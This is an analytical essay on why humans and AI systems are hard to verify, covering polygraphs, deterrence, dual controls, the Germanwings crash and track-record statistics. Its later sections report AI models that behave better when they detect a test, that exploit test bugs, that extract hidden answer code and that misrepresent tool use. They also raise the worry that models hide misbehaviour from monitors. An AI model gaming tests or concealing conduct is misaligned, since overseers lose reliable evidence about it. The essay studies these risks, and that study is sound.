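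Zerilli and colleagues therefore want the same kind of explanation for decisions by people and by algorithms, in terms of ordinary reasons. They would not normally insist on seeing an algorithm's inner workings, because nobody asks a judge to describe her brain.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that AI systems are as transparent as people. He denies that we should therefore treat them alike, because what the hidden processes behind a decision can lead to also matters. In people, these processes evolved slowly in similar environments and are much the same in everyone. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different purposes. Their hidden processes may lead to decisions that no human would make, such as turning the universe into paper clips.

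He does not favor people merely because they are human. If new kinds of humans appeared as rapidly as new AI systems and differed as much, he would not entrust decisions to them either. There might be no relevant difference between humans and opaque AI if there were only one kind of opaque AI, it changed as slowly as we do, and people had found it predictable over a long time.

Hill's reason is about explanations, but it matters even more for verification. A patient who has never met her surgeon still knows, because he is human, that he gets tired, doesn't want to go to prison, and almost certainly has no wish to kill her. This general knowledge partly substitutes for verification. It helps explain how we can justifiably trust people whom nobody has verified, and why that trust doesn't automatically extend to machines. But Hill goes too far in calling the hidden processes of humans safe,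 since people have planned wars and genocides and will probably do so again.

Zerilli and colleagues' argument carries over only in part. If people are unreliable about their own motives, interviewing them cannot provide the accurate description a verifier needs, which supports parity. But ordinary reasons may be enough to explain a decision without being enough to verify an agent. A judge's explanation concerns one decision she has already made, and a higher court can examine whether her reasons support it. A verifier has to cover everything she will ever do, and her reasons for refusing bail on Monday reveal little about that.

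Some philosophers defend a double standard by appealing to design. Engineers can inspect and change the design of an algorithm, but nobody can do the same with a brain, and the people who choose a design bear more responsibility for what it does. The 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, shows why this matters. A faulty sensor caused the flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly, and all 189 people on board died. The software relied on a single sensor, a design flaw that a reviewer could have found before the plane carried passengers. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it leaves out this flaw.

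Almost the same reason applies to verification. A verifier works from a description of the agent, so it is fair to demand a description from anyone who can supply one.

The demand is harder to meet for large neural networks, because engineers can't yet interpret most of their parameters and may not be able to explain their behaviour by ordinary reasons instead. A network that recognises dogs in photographs may rely on a combination of pixel values that corresponds to nothing we would call a belief about dogs. We predict people largely by working out what they believe and want, so a verifier who can't do this with a network lacks one of our best methods for predicting people.

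### Whether confidence without proof is justified

A sceptic can agree that we are confident in some people but deny that we know this confidence is justified. Travellers catch flights without a proof that their plans will work. Their informal reasoning usually succeeds, but nobody has a complete theory of why it does or when it will fail. It may depend on unidentified features of familiar situations that new situations lack.

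This doubt undermines itself if it is used as a reason to trust only proofs. Anyone who relies on a proof also trusts, without proof, the person who chose the axioms, the program that checked the steps and the hardware it ran on. The sceptic would also have no grounds for preferring a surgeon with a thousand successful operations to one who has never operated.

A more limited doubt is harder to dismiss. Informal confidence works best where mistakes come to light quickly and often enough for people to learn from them, as many surgical mistakes do. Nobody has that kind of experience with AI systems far more capable than people, so the same confidence would be less justified in them than in a surgeon. This doubt does not restore the bridge premise, because experience gained over time may resolve it but cannot make an undecidable question decidable.

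How much confidence is enough also depends on the stakes. Being 99% sure of catching a flight is a good enough reason to leave for the airport, but being 99% sure that a system will not kill everyone is not a good enough reason to switch it on.

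## How incentives and checks make people reliable without proof

Banks, airlines and government laboratories depend on people whom nobody has verified. Some examine employees to find out whether they are dangerous. More often, these institutions set things up so that employees have more to lose than to gain from doing harm, or so that one person can't do much harm alone.

### Looking for spies with a polygraph

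The polygraph, or lie detector, is an attempt to verify people by inspection. It records a person's heart rate and other bodily processes while an examiner asks questions. The examiner then infers from the charts whether the person is lying. Several US agencies have used it to screen their staff for spies.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculates what polygraph screening could achieve in a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. The calculation assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten. That is higher accuracy than the research gives reason to expect. The agency still has to decide how suspicious a chart must look before someone fails.

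| Threshold | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal staff flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 |

At the sensitive threshold, 1,606 people fail, and all but eight of them are loyal. At the lenient threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of the staff correctly, but declaring everyone loyal would be correct for 99.9% of them.

The main reason is that spies are rare. If half of the 10,000 were spies, the same test at the sensitive threshold would catch 4,000 of them and flag about 800 loyal employees, so five out of six people who failed would be spies. Doctors who screen for rare diseases have the same problem, but they usually have a more accurate test for patients whose first result is positive. The National Research Council found no such test for people who fail a polygraph.

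These counts come from a hypothetical workforce, and real screening is probably less accurate. All 57 studies behind the council's accuracy estimate concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes in which little depended on the result. A screening examiner doesn't know what she is looking for, so she has to ask vague questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. Loyal employees may be unsure of the answer, or afraid that nobody will believe them, and fear affects the charts much as lying does. Spies have good reason to learn how to control their responses. The polygraph fails as a verifier because the bodily signs it records are not specific to lying, a problem unrelated to undecidability.

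The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for the US Department of Energy to rely on when screening its laboratory staff. The department later cut the number of employees covered by its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

Polygraphs may still discourage spying and prompt confessions, but this effect depends only on employees believing that they work. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is real. It also warned that security officials may trust the test too and relax their other precautions.

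### Deterrence

An employee who expects to be caught if she misbehaves may behave well whatever her character. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Gary Becker analyses crime as an ordinary choice. In his account, a person commits an offence if she expects to gain more from it than from spending her time and money in another way.

Let Y be her gain from the offence, p the probability of conviction, and f the punishment, converted into money. If U is her utility function, her expected utility from the offence is

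p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y).

If she cares only about the average amount of money she ends up with, this comes to Y − pf, and she refrains when pf is greater than Y. Suppose a company treasurer could embezzle 50,000 euros and would have a 20% chance of conviction. To deter her, the penalty must exceed 250,000 euros. Returning the money counts towards this, so a court would have to take back the 50,000 and impose a further loss of more than 200,000.

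The threat of punishment fails to deter an employee from stealing if she doesn't have enough to lose. If conviction would cost her at most 100,000 euros, a 20% chance of it deters her only from thefts below 20,000. To deter a theft of 50,000, the company could raise the chance of conviction above 50%, or it could make sure she never controls more than 20,000 euros at a time. Prison increases what she has to lose. Becker converts a prison sentence into money by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value she places on her freedom, so the same sentence usually costs a well-paid person more. Deterrence is therefore weakest for people with little income and few prospects.

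Raising the penalty is usually cheaper than catching more offenders. Becker shows that if people responded only to pf, the chance of conviction multiplied by the punishment, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few offenders and punish them very severely. He thinks this helps explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of capture. But at a 1% chance of conviction, the penalty needed to deter the treasurer would exceed five million euros, which she could never pay, and Becker notes that juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe.

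People with experience of the courts commonly say that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In Becker's model, this means that offenders like taking risks. A 40% chance of losing 125,000 euros and a 20% chance of losing 250,000 both cost 50,000 euros on average, but someone who likes risk prefers the second, so the first deters him more. A simpler explanation is that many offenders ignore small chances of punishment or don't know what the penalty is.

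Becker cites two studies that compared seven kinds of serious crime across US states. States where conviction was more likely or punishment harsher had fewer offences. Deterrence predicts this, but some of the causation may run the other way, since police overwhelmed by crime solve a smaller share of it.

A company does not have to know whether its treasurer is honest, because the same penalty deters anyone who weighs the gain against the risk. Much of the policing that Arvan recommends for AI works on people in the same way. Deterrence does not work on someone who acts on impulse, or who expects to be dead before anyone can punish him.

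### Repeated dealings

People who expect to deal with each other again can often do without courts. A fishmonger who supplies a restaurant earns 1,000 euros a month from honest deliveries. He could make 5,000 euros once by passing off cheap fish as expensive fish, but the restaurant would notice and never buy from him again.

Write c for what honesty pays each period and d for what a single betrayal pays. Money next month is worth less to him than money now, partly because the restaurant may have closed by then. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what one euro next month is worth to him today. Honest dealing is then worth

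c + δc + δ²c + ... = c / (1 − δ).

He earns at least as much by staying honest if this is at least d, which requires δ to be at least 1 − c/d. If c is 1,000 euros and d is 5,000 euros, the threshold is 0.8. At a discount factor of 0.9, the relationship is worth 10,000 euros, twice what he could get by cheating. At 0.7, it is worth about 3,300 euros, which is less than he could get by cheating.

Even a patient fishmonger can fall below the threshold if the restaurant he supplies is likely enough to close. Suppose a euro that he is sure to receive next month is worth 0.98 to him today. If the restaurant has a 10% chance of closing each month, δ is 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.88, and he stays honest. At a 25% chance, δ is about 0.74, and he cheats.

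The condition also fails if both sides know when the relationship will end. In the last month the supplier has no future orders to lose, so he cheats. The restaurant can foresee this and will not reward honesty in the month before, so he has no reason to be honest in that month either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first. In practice, cooperation rarely breaks down so completely, because few people know exactly when a relationship will end and many have other reasons to be honest.

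The customer must also be likely to notice cheating. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the restaurant has only a 40% chance of recognising the cheap fish. If the seller cheats once, he gets 5,000 euros and has a 60% chance of keeping a customer whose future orders are worth 9,000. He makes 10,400 euros on average, slightly more than the 10,000 he gets by staying honest. Unlike a diner served stale fish, a patient can seldom tell whether she was cheated with an unnecessary operation, so the risk of losing her future custom does less to keep the surgeon honest.

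### Two signatures

A company can also require two people for a single act, such as one employee to enter a payment and another to approve it. If each has a 0.01 probability of being corrupt, independently of the other, the probability that both are corrupt is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Two corrupt employees would still have to find each other, and asking a colleague to collude is dangerous when 99 in 100 are honest.

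This calculation assumes that the two employees become corrupt independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of the corruption has a shared cause, such as a manager who puts pressure on the whole office. The probability that both are corrupt for that reason is 0.001, and the probability that both are corrupt for separate reasons is about 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.00008. The total is about 0.0011, eleven times the original figure.

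Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly separate safeguards fail for one shared reason. Adding more people hardly reduces this risk. If all three signers were independent, a third signature would cut the risk from one in 10,000 to one in a million, but with the shared cause it only cuts it from about 11 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000. The company would do better to choose an approver from another office, whom the manager has no power over. A shared cause need not involve dishonesty. Several fingerprint examiners confirmed the false match to Brandon Mayfield because they were all comparing the same two similar prints.

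The second person also has to check the payments. If the approver signs half of them without reading them, a corrupt colleague gets a false payment through about half the time. The probability of a loss is then about 0.005, fifty times as high as with two careful people. Approvers easily stop reading, because after seeing a thousand correct payments they expect the next one to be correct too.

A two-person check works only if neither person can complete the act alone. A bank can refuse a payment that lacks a second signature, but either pilot of an airliner can push its nose down.

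### The Germanwings crash

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf crashed in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. According to the *Final Report* (2016) of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, the co-pilot waited until the captain had left the cockpit, and within half a minute of the door closing he changed the target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest setting available. He kept the door locked and did not answer the radio. The cockpit recorder picked up the entry buzzer, then knocking, and in the last two minutes violent blows on the door.

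No threat of punishment can deter a pilot who means to die in the crash. The airline and the authorities relied instead on medical exams, and on pilots to report any decline in their health between exams. The co-pilot had suffered a severe depressive episode in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate would become invalid if he relapsed. In December 2014 he fell ill again and began seeing doctors. Two weeks before the crash, one of them diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. Neither he nor any of his doctors told the aviation authorities, and he did not give Germanwings all of his sick notes.

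BEA suggests that the Germanwings co-pilot probably feared losing his right to fly. He also had no specific insurance against the loss of income, and German rules did not make clear when a doctor should put public safety before confidentiality. The system depended on honest reports from pilots, but a pilot who reported an illness risked losing his licence and income. Becker's comparison of gains and losses, which explains theft, also explains why a pilot might hide an illness. BEA recommended measures to soften the consequences of losing a licence.

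The captain was also a safeguard, since he could have tried to stop the descent, but the cockpit door, built to keep hijackers out, kept him out too. BEA did not recommend redesigning the door. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators as saying, "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides."

Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent precautions. Typically, a flight attendant would replace a pilot who left the cockpit. In July 2015 an EASA task force advised keeping the rule and reviewing its benefits after a year. A German task force also thought the rule made flying safer, but the pilots' and flight attendants' unions suggested that it could be dropped. Critics worried that it would give more people access to the cockpit. In March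 2016 some countries still opposed making it compulsory, as The Express Tribune (2016) reported. Later that year EASA relaxed its recommendation and let each airline decide based on its own risk assessment. Lufthansa and other German airlines dropped the rule in 2017.

Earlier crashes give some reason to doubt how much a second person can do. In 1994 the captain of a Royal Air Maroc plane deliberately flew it into the ground with the co-pilot in the cockpit, and 44 people died. In 1982 a Japan Airlines captain with schizophrenia pushed the control column forward just before landing. His co-pilot pulled back but could not raise the nose, and 24 people died. If trained pilots could not prevent these crashes, a flight attendant would probably do no better.

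A second person in the cockpit could open the door for a pilot who was locked out. The Germanwings co-pilot waited until he was alone, which suggests that even a bystander might have made a difference. On a British Airways flight in 1996, a first officer said he was frightened of the altitude. The captain called the purser to the cockpit and diverted to Lyon, where the plane landed safely. A list of crashes leaves out every pilot who didn't crash his plane because he was never alone, so it understates how useful a second person is.

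### Who guards the guardians

Someone has to carry out every check, and that person may need checking too. The Roman poet Juvenal raised the problem in a satire about husbands who set guards over their wives but can't trust the guards. In Plato's *Republic*, by contrast, Glaucon thinks it absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) tried to explain why enforcement often works even though nobody has an infinite supply of guards. His definition of success resembles Becker's condition. People choose among everything they could do, legal or illegal, and enforcement succeeds if the illegal options are less attractive than the legal ones.

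Some enforcement needs no guards. Hurwicz gives the example of car parks with devices that slash the tyres of any car that leaves by the wrong exit. Sometimes the chain of guards ends with a person who is honest by conviction and has enough power or standing to restrain the others. Hurwicz calls such people "intervenors" and thinks that they exist but are rare, and that well-functioning societies try to choose them as judges.

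A chain can also end without intervenors. Suppose the police are corrupt and so are the officials who supervise them. If those officials are elected, voters can vote them out. Voters are the top of the chain, and they need no guard above them because they are also the people the police protect, so they suffer from bad policing themselves.

Ambition can also lead people to enforce the rules. In one of Hurwicz's examples, the members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Unelected higher judicial officials ended this with a sting operation. It advanced their careers and protected them from blame, so they had more to gain from exposing the bribery than from ignoring it, and may have acted entirely out of self-interest. Requiring two signatures would have been useless in that agency, because the same bribes bought everyone's silence.

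Hurwicz also describes a circle in which guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. He says this works if being watched keeps a guard honest, which is a large assumption. If all three are honest, each can expect his watcher to report him if he steals, so they stay honest. If all three share the loot, nobody has a reason to report anyone, and the corruption can last just as long. Hurwicz recognises the general problem that a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing from obeying the law when everyone else breaks it. He gives Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, as an example of a law that was never effectively enforced.

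Gumbau Mezquita reaches a much bleaker conclusion about AI systems that supervise one another. He imagines a tower in which each system checks the one below. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks can inspect only part of that system's behaviour, so it can miss any harm in the rest. A stronger supervisor is as hard to verify as the system itself. However tall the tower, nobody has certified the system at the top, so every certificate issued lower down depends on an unverified supervisor.

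The last step has the same gap as the bridge premise, because his theorem about self-modifying systems does not rule out certifying the particular supervisor at the top.

Hurwicz never claims that his guards provide such a certificate, so he isn't contradicted if none is possible. Voters can be misled, and an ambitious official may find that bribes pay better than promotion. Hurwicz wants supervision to keep people honest, and a circle of guards can do this because each has something to fear from the next. Gumbau Mezquita wants proof, which a circle of certificates can't provide because each is valid only if the others are. He grants that supervision can make it harder in practice for a failure to go undetected. Whether AI supervisors would fear anything as human guards do is a separate question.

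His argument about weak supervisors also assumes that the system can tailor its behaviour to what the supervisor will inspect. Human auditors prevent such tailoring by choosing what to inspect at random. Suppose an auditor with no special talent checks one invoice in ten, and an employee can't tell which. A single false invoice has a 90% chance of getting through. If the employee submits thirty false invoices, the chance that all of them get through is 0.9^30, or about 4%. The auditor will probably miss a small fraud but catch a repeated one before it grows much larger.

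### How much wrongdoing to accept

Becker does not think that a society should try to stop every offence. He asks, in words that he admits sound strange, "how many offenses should be permitted". He answers by adding up what crime costs everyone:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO.

Here O is the number of offences and D(O) is the damage they do, less what the offenders gain. C(p, O) is the cost of catching and convicting a share p of the offenders. The last term is the cost to society of punishing them, where b is close to zero for fines, which only transfer money, and above one for prison. The best policy minimises the total, L. Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* that because enforcement is costly, there is an optimal amount of crime, which is usually above zero.

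A shop that loses 100,000 euros a year to thieves might cut this to 40,000 by hiring a guard for 30,000. A second guard at the same wage might cut it to 25,000. The total cost of theft and wages would be 70,000 euros with one guard and 85,000 with two, so the owner should hire one guard and accept the remaining theft.

This works because a shop can survive the thefts that still happen. If a single theft could ruin the owner, she would have to plan for more than the average year. She might hire the second guard, or keep the most valuable stock in a safe. Guards reduce the number of thefts and a safe limits what one thief can take, but she still can't be sure that nobody will rob her tomorrow.

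## What a track record can and cannot show

A shopkeeper deciding whether to leave an assistant alone with the till will usually consider how the assistant has behaved so far. A track record is this kind of observed past behaviour, used as evidence about future behaviour. How much it shows depends partly on arithmetic, which is the same for people and machines.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose that an agent has completed n tasks without a failure, and that each task had the same probability p of ending in failure, independently of the rest. The probability of a clean record is then (1 − p)^n. If p were high, such a record would have taken a lot of luck. By the usual convention, statisticians set aside every value of p that would produce so clean a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so it is

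1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n this upper limit is close to 3/n. For a surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a serious mistake, the limit is 0.99%, or about one in 100. Her true rate may be much lower, but 300 operations are too few to show it. To bring the limit down to one in 1,000, she would need about 3,000 operations without a serious mistake.

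### One failure in a billion hours

Some machines have to be far more reliable than that. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners as less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because if one critical system just met the requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

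By the 3/n bound, showing that a system meets this requirement takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 342,000 years for a single agent working day and night. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a stricter target, one failure in 10 billion hours. Testers would have to wait more than a million years, on average, to see one copy of such a system fail, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging of six real programs and estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

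The 3/n bound does not give the probability that an agent will go on working. Littlewood and Strigini calculate this with Bayes' theorem, which combines what an observer believed beforehand with what she has seen since. If she starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After an agent has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one, but only a one in ten chance that it will run for another 9,000. For an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, an observer must already have watched a billion.

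An observer with good reason to expect reliability can be more confident. In a simple version of the model, her prior belief counts as b hours of clean running she has already seen, and the probability of t more clean hours after a clean test of t₀ hours becomes (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t). For even odds on a million more hours after a test of only 1,000, b has to be 999,000, so nearly all her confidence comes from what she believed before the test.

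Later researchers have looked for ways to use prior knowledge without being too optimistic. One is conservative Bayesian inference, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies to self-driving cars. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, then assumes the worst case consistent with them. Suppose she wants 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. By the 3/n bound, she would need about 3,000 clean tasks. But if she is already 90% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000, the worst case is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly one in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is just over one in 1,000. She then needs only about 830 clean tasks.

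That is a large reduction, but she has to justify the 90%. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) expect substantial gains when a car's design itself gives strong reason to believe it is safe. Medical training and exams give a surgeon's first patients a similar reason for confidence when they have no record to go on.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, concluded that their basic message was still valid after twenty years. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since how much dependability anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt was now whether the simulation was accurate and whether the program that marked the results could be trusted.

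No human record comes near these levels either. Someone who works eight hours a day, 250 days a year, for forty years works 80,000 hours, so a spotless career shows at best that they fail less than once in about 27,000 hours. Institutions cope by not depending on any one person to be that reliable, and engineers can likewise avoid depending on any one piece of software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which designers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further safety has to come from separate mechanisms.

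### How professions make records informative

These calculations assume that the agent's behaviour is stable, that future tasks resemble past ones, that tasks are independent trials, and that the agent isn't behaving well just to build a record. Professions are organised in ways that make these assumptions closer to true.

A trainee surgeon starts by assisting and closing wounds, goes on to routine operations under supervision, and only later does difficult ones alone. At each stage the new work is similar to what she has already done, and someone more experienced can step in. Licences also limit people to the kind of work in their record. An airline pilot who has flown one type of aircraft for years usually needs further training and a test before flying a very different one.

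Regular medical exams and flight checks are meant to catch changes in a pilot, but they did not catch the Germanwings co-pilot's relapse. It is also doubtful that the outcomes in a track record are independent. A surgeon who has learned a faulty technique may use it on 300 healthy young patients without harm and then harm every frail one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases like this, in which one failure can make the next more likely.

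Engineers have a method similar to gradually giving a person more responsibility. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this method, called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company releases self-driving cars in stages. The company limits the risk at first and uses each period of safe driving to support a prediction about a longer period.

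### Careless agents and agents who wait

The assumption about strategy is the hardest to do without. Suppose an employer believes that 89% of applicants are reliable and never fail, 10% are careless and fail at 1% of their tasks whatever is at stake, and 1% do perfect work until a single betrayal would bring them more than 100,000 euros. She hires someone who completes 1,000 tasks without a failure, none of them involving more than 10,000 euros.

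A careless agent has a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure. The other two kinds are certain to do so. By Bayes' theorem, the employer multiplies the share of each kind by its probability of producing this record, then divides by the sum of these products.

| Kind of agent | Probability before | Chance of a clean record | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
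| Reliable | 89% | 1 | 98.9% |
| Careless | 10% | 0.00004 | 0.0005% |
| Waiting for high stakes | 1% | 1 | 1.1% |

The record has almost ruled out carelessness, but it doesn't help distinguish the reliable agent from the one who is waiting. The odds between those two are still 89 to 1, as they were before the first task, and another million small tasks wouldn't change them. The probability that the agent is waiting rose from 1% to 1.1% only because the careless agents dropped out. If there had been no careless agents, it would have stayed at 1%.

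The calculation doesn't depend on what the agent is. It could be a bookkeeper who has handled petty cash honestly for ten years but would steal the pension fund, or an AI system that pays small invoices correctly but would divert a large transfer. Arvan's rule about lying from a certain date has the same structure, except that the behavior changes at a date instead of a sum of money.

Suppose the threat of punishment deters a treasurer only from small thefts. Until she controls a large sum, her record will be as clean as an honest person's. She need not be plotting anything, and she may believe that she is honest.

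A track record is evidence against betrayal at the levels of temptation an agent has already resisted. Suppose there is a 97% chance that an employee would never betray her company, and a 1% chance each that the smallest sum she would betray it for is 10,000, 100,000 or a million euros. If she then handles 200,000 euros honestly, only the million-euro threshold remains possible, and the probability that she would ever betray the company falls from 3% to about 1%. Gradually increasing an agent's responsibility therefore gives evidence against some kinds of dishonesty as well as carelessness. But her record can't show how she would handle a million euros until someone has trusted her with that much, and if the harmful act is one that nobody would survive, no record at that level can exist.

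The employer could also stage the temptation, as the officials in Hurwicz's example did when they exposed bribery with a sting. She learns something from this only if the employee believes the temptation is real.

### Whether AI systems behave the same way in tests

Before releasing a new AI model, developers learn much of what they know about it from staged situations of this kind. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested "evaluation awareness."

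Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *EvalDetectBench* by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the same kind of accuracy index that the National Research Council used for the polygraph, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model did best. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later.

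Conventional tests are often easy to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts as tests or real conversations. It labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test, but only 5.38% of those from real conversations. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

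Recognising a test distorts the record only if the model behaves differently as a result, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* reviews earlier studies, all in English. In one of them, only five of 25 models showed a difference of more than one percentage point in how often they complied with requests, and another found that voicing awareness of a test had little effect on what models did. (The review is part of *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which asks whether such findings hold in five Indian languages.)

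Newer models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. In November, a forum post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reported an experiment with a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The post describes these results as very tentative. It also reports that Fable 5.2 cheated on few of the tasks in a benchmark built from such temptations, yet exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming task. Anyone relying on the benchmark would have thought the model more honest than it was.

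Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In a study that OpenAI published in November, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models voiced awareness of being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, against 5% to 23% in real use, but their beliefs about the test's purpose mattered more. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which would mean ignoring the warnings. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

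Evaluation awareness is hard to correct for because researchers can't observe it directly. They mostly count how often a model mentions being tested, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model may notice a test without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore also looked at internal activity in Mythos 5.2. Its investigators linked a belief about being tested to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no indication of whether such beliefs made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

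Cheating also makes even a test score hard to interpret. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, in hours of human work. The model exploited bugs in the tests and used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400) if it left them out. METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

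METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, because monitoring that catches cheating would probably catch something worse. It would be more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. A clean record could then come from a model that had improved or from one that had become better at hiding its misbehaviour, just as the employer's thousand small tasks could be done by an honest employee or by a dishonest one who was waiting.

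People also behave differently when they know someone is testing them. Learner drivers, for example, check their mirrors more often with an examiner in the car. But most of a surgeon's record comes from operations on real patients rather than tests. An AI model acquires a record of that kind only after its release, which is too late to inform the decision to release it.

Williams and colleagues tried to make advance testing more like real use. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified these as tests about as rarely as it did real conversations. The method also predicted fairly well how often a new model would misbehave. Its predictions were usually within a factor of two to five, but some were far off. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting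 this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2.

"Humans as unverifiable agents" acknowledges that a track record cannot rule out rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including such a failure. By the 3/n bound, a million conversations without a failure show only that the failure rate is below three in a million.

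### When a new version replaces the old one

Developers replace their models every few months, so a record soon describes a system that fewer and fewer people use. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and 11 became at least 1.5 times more or less common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A new version can also misbehave in ways its predecessor never did, as GPT-5.1 did with the browser trick.

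Even a small repair to a program can invalidate its track record. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. The only way they see to become confident that a fix hasn't done this is to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which covers self-driving cars among other machines, therefore requires that tests used to support a reliability claim be run on the same version of the software. Some later methods carry evidence from one version to the next, but they need an extra assumption, such as that the change was an improvement, which is often what people want to find out about a new AI model.

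The developer's own record may still be evidence that its next system will be safe. If all n of a company's systems have been safe, and an observer started with no opinion about its methods, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will be safe at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, the eleventh would therefore have a 1 in 12 chance of being unsafe. They think even this is probably optimistic, since the new product may differ from the old ones in some important way.

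A surgeon also changes as she learns new techniques and gets older, but she keeps most of her habits from one year to the next. A new model is more like a new graduate of the same medical school. The hospital has reason to expect that she is competent because her teachers' earlier students were, but it still has to supervise her first operations.

### What parallel copies add

AI systems can build up a track record faster than people can, because a company can run many copies of the same model at once. A million copies would need only 125 days to accumulate the 3 billion hours that a single agent could never complete. Because the copies are identical, what one does is direct evidence of what another would do in the same situation, whereas a surgeon's record is only weak evidence about a colleague with different habits and training.

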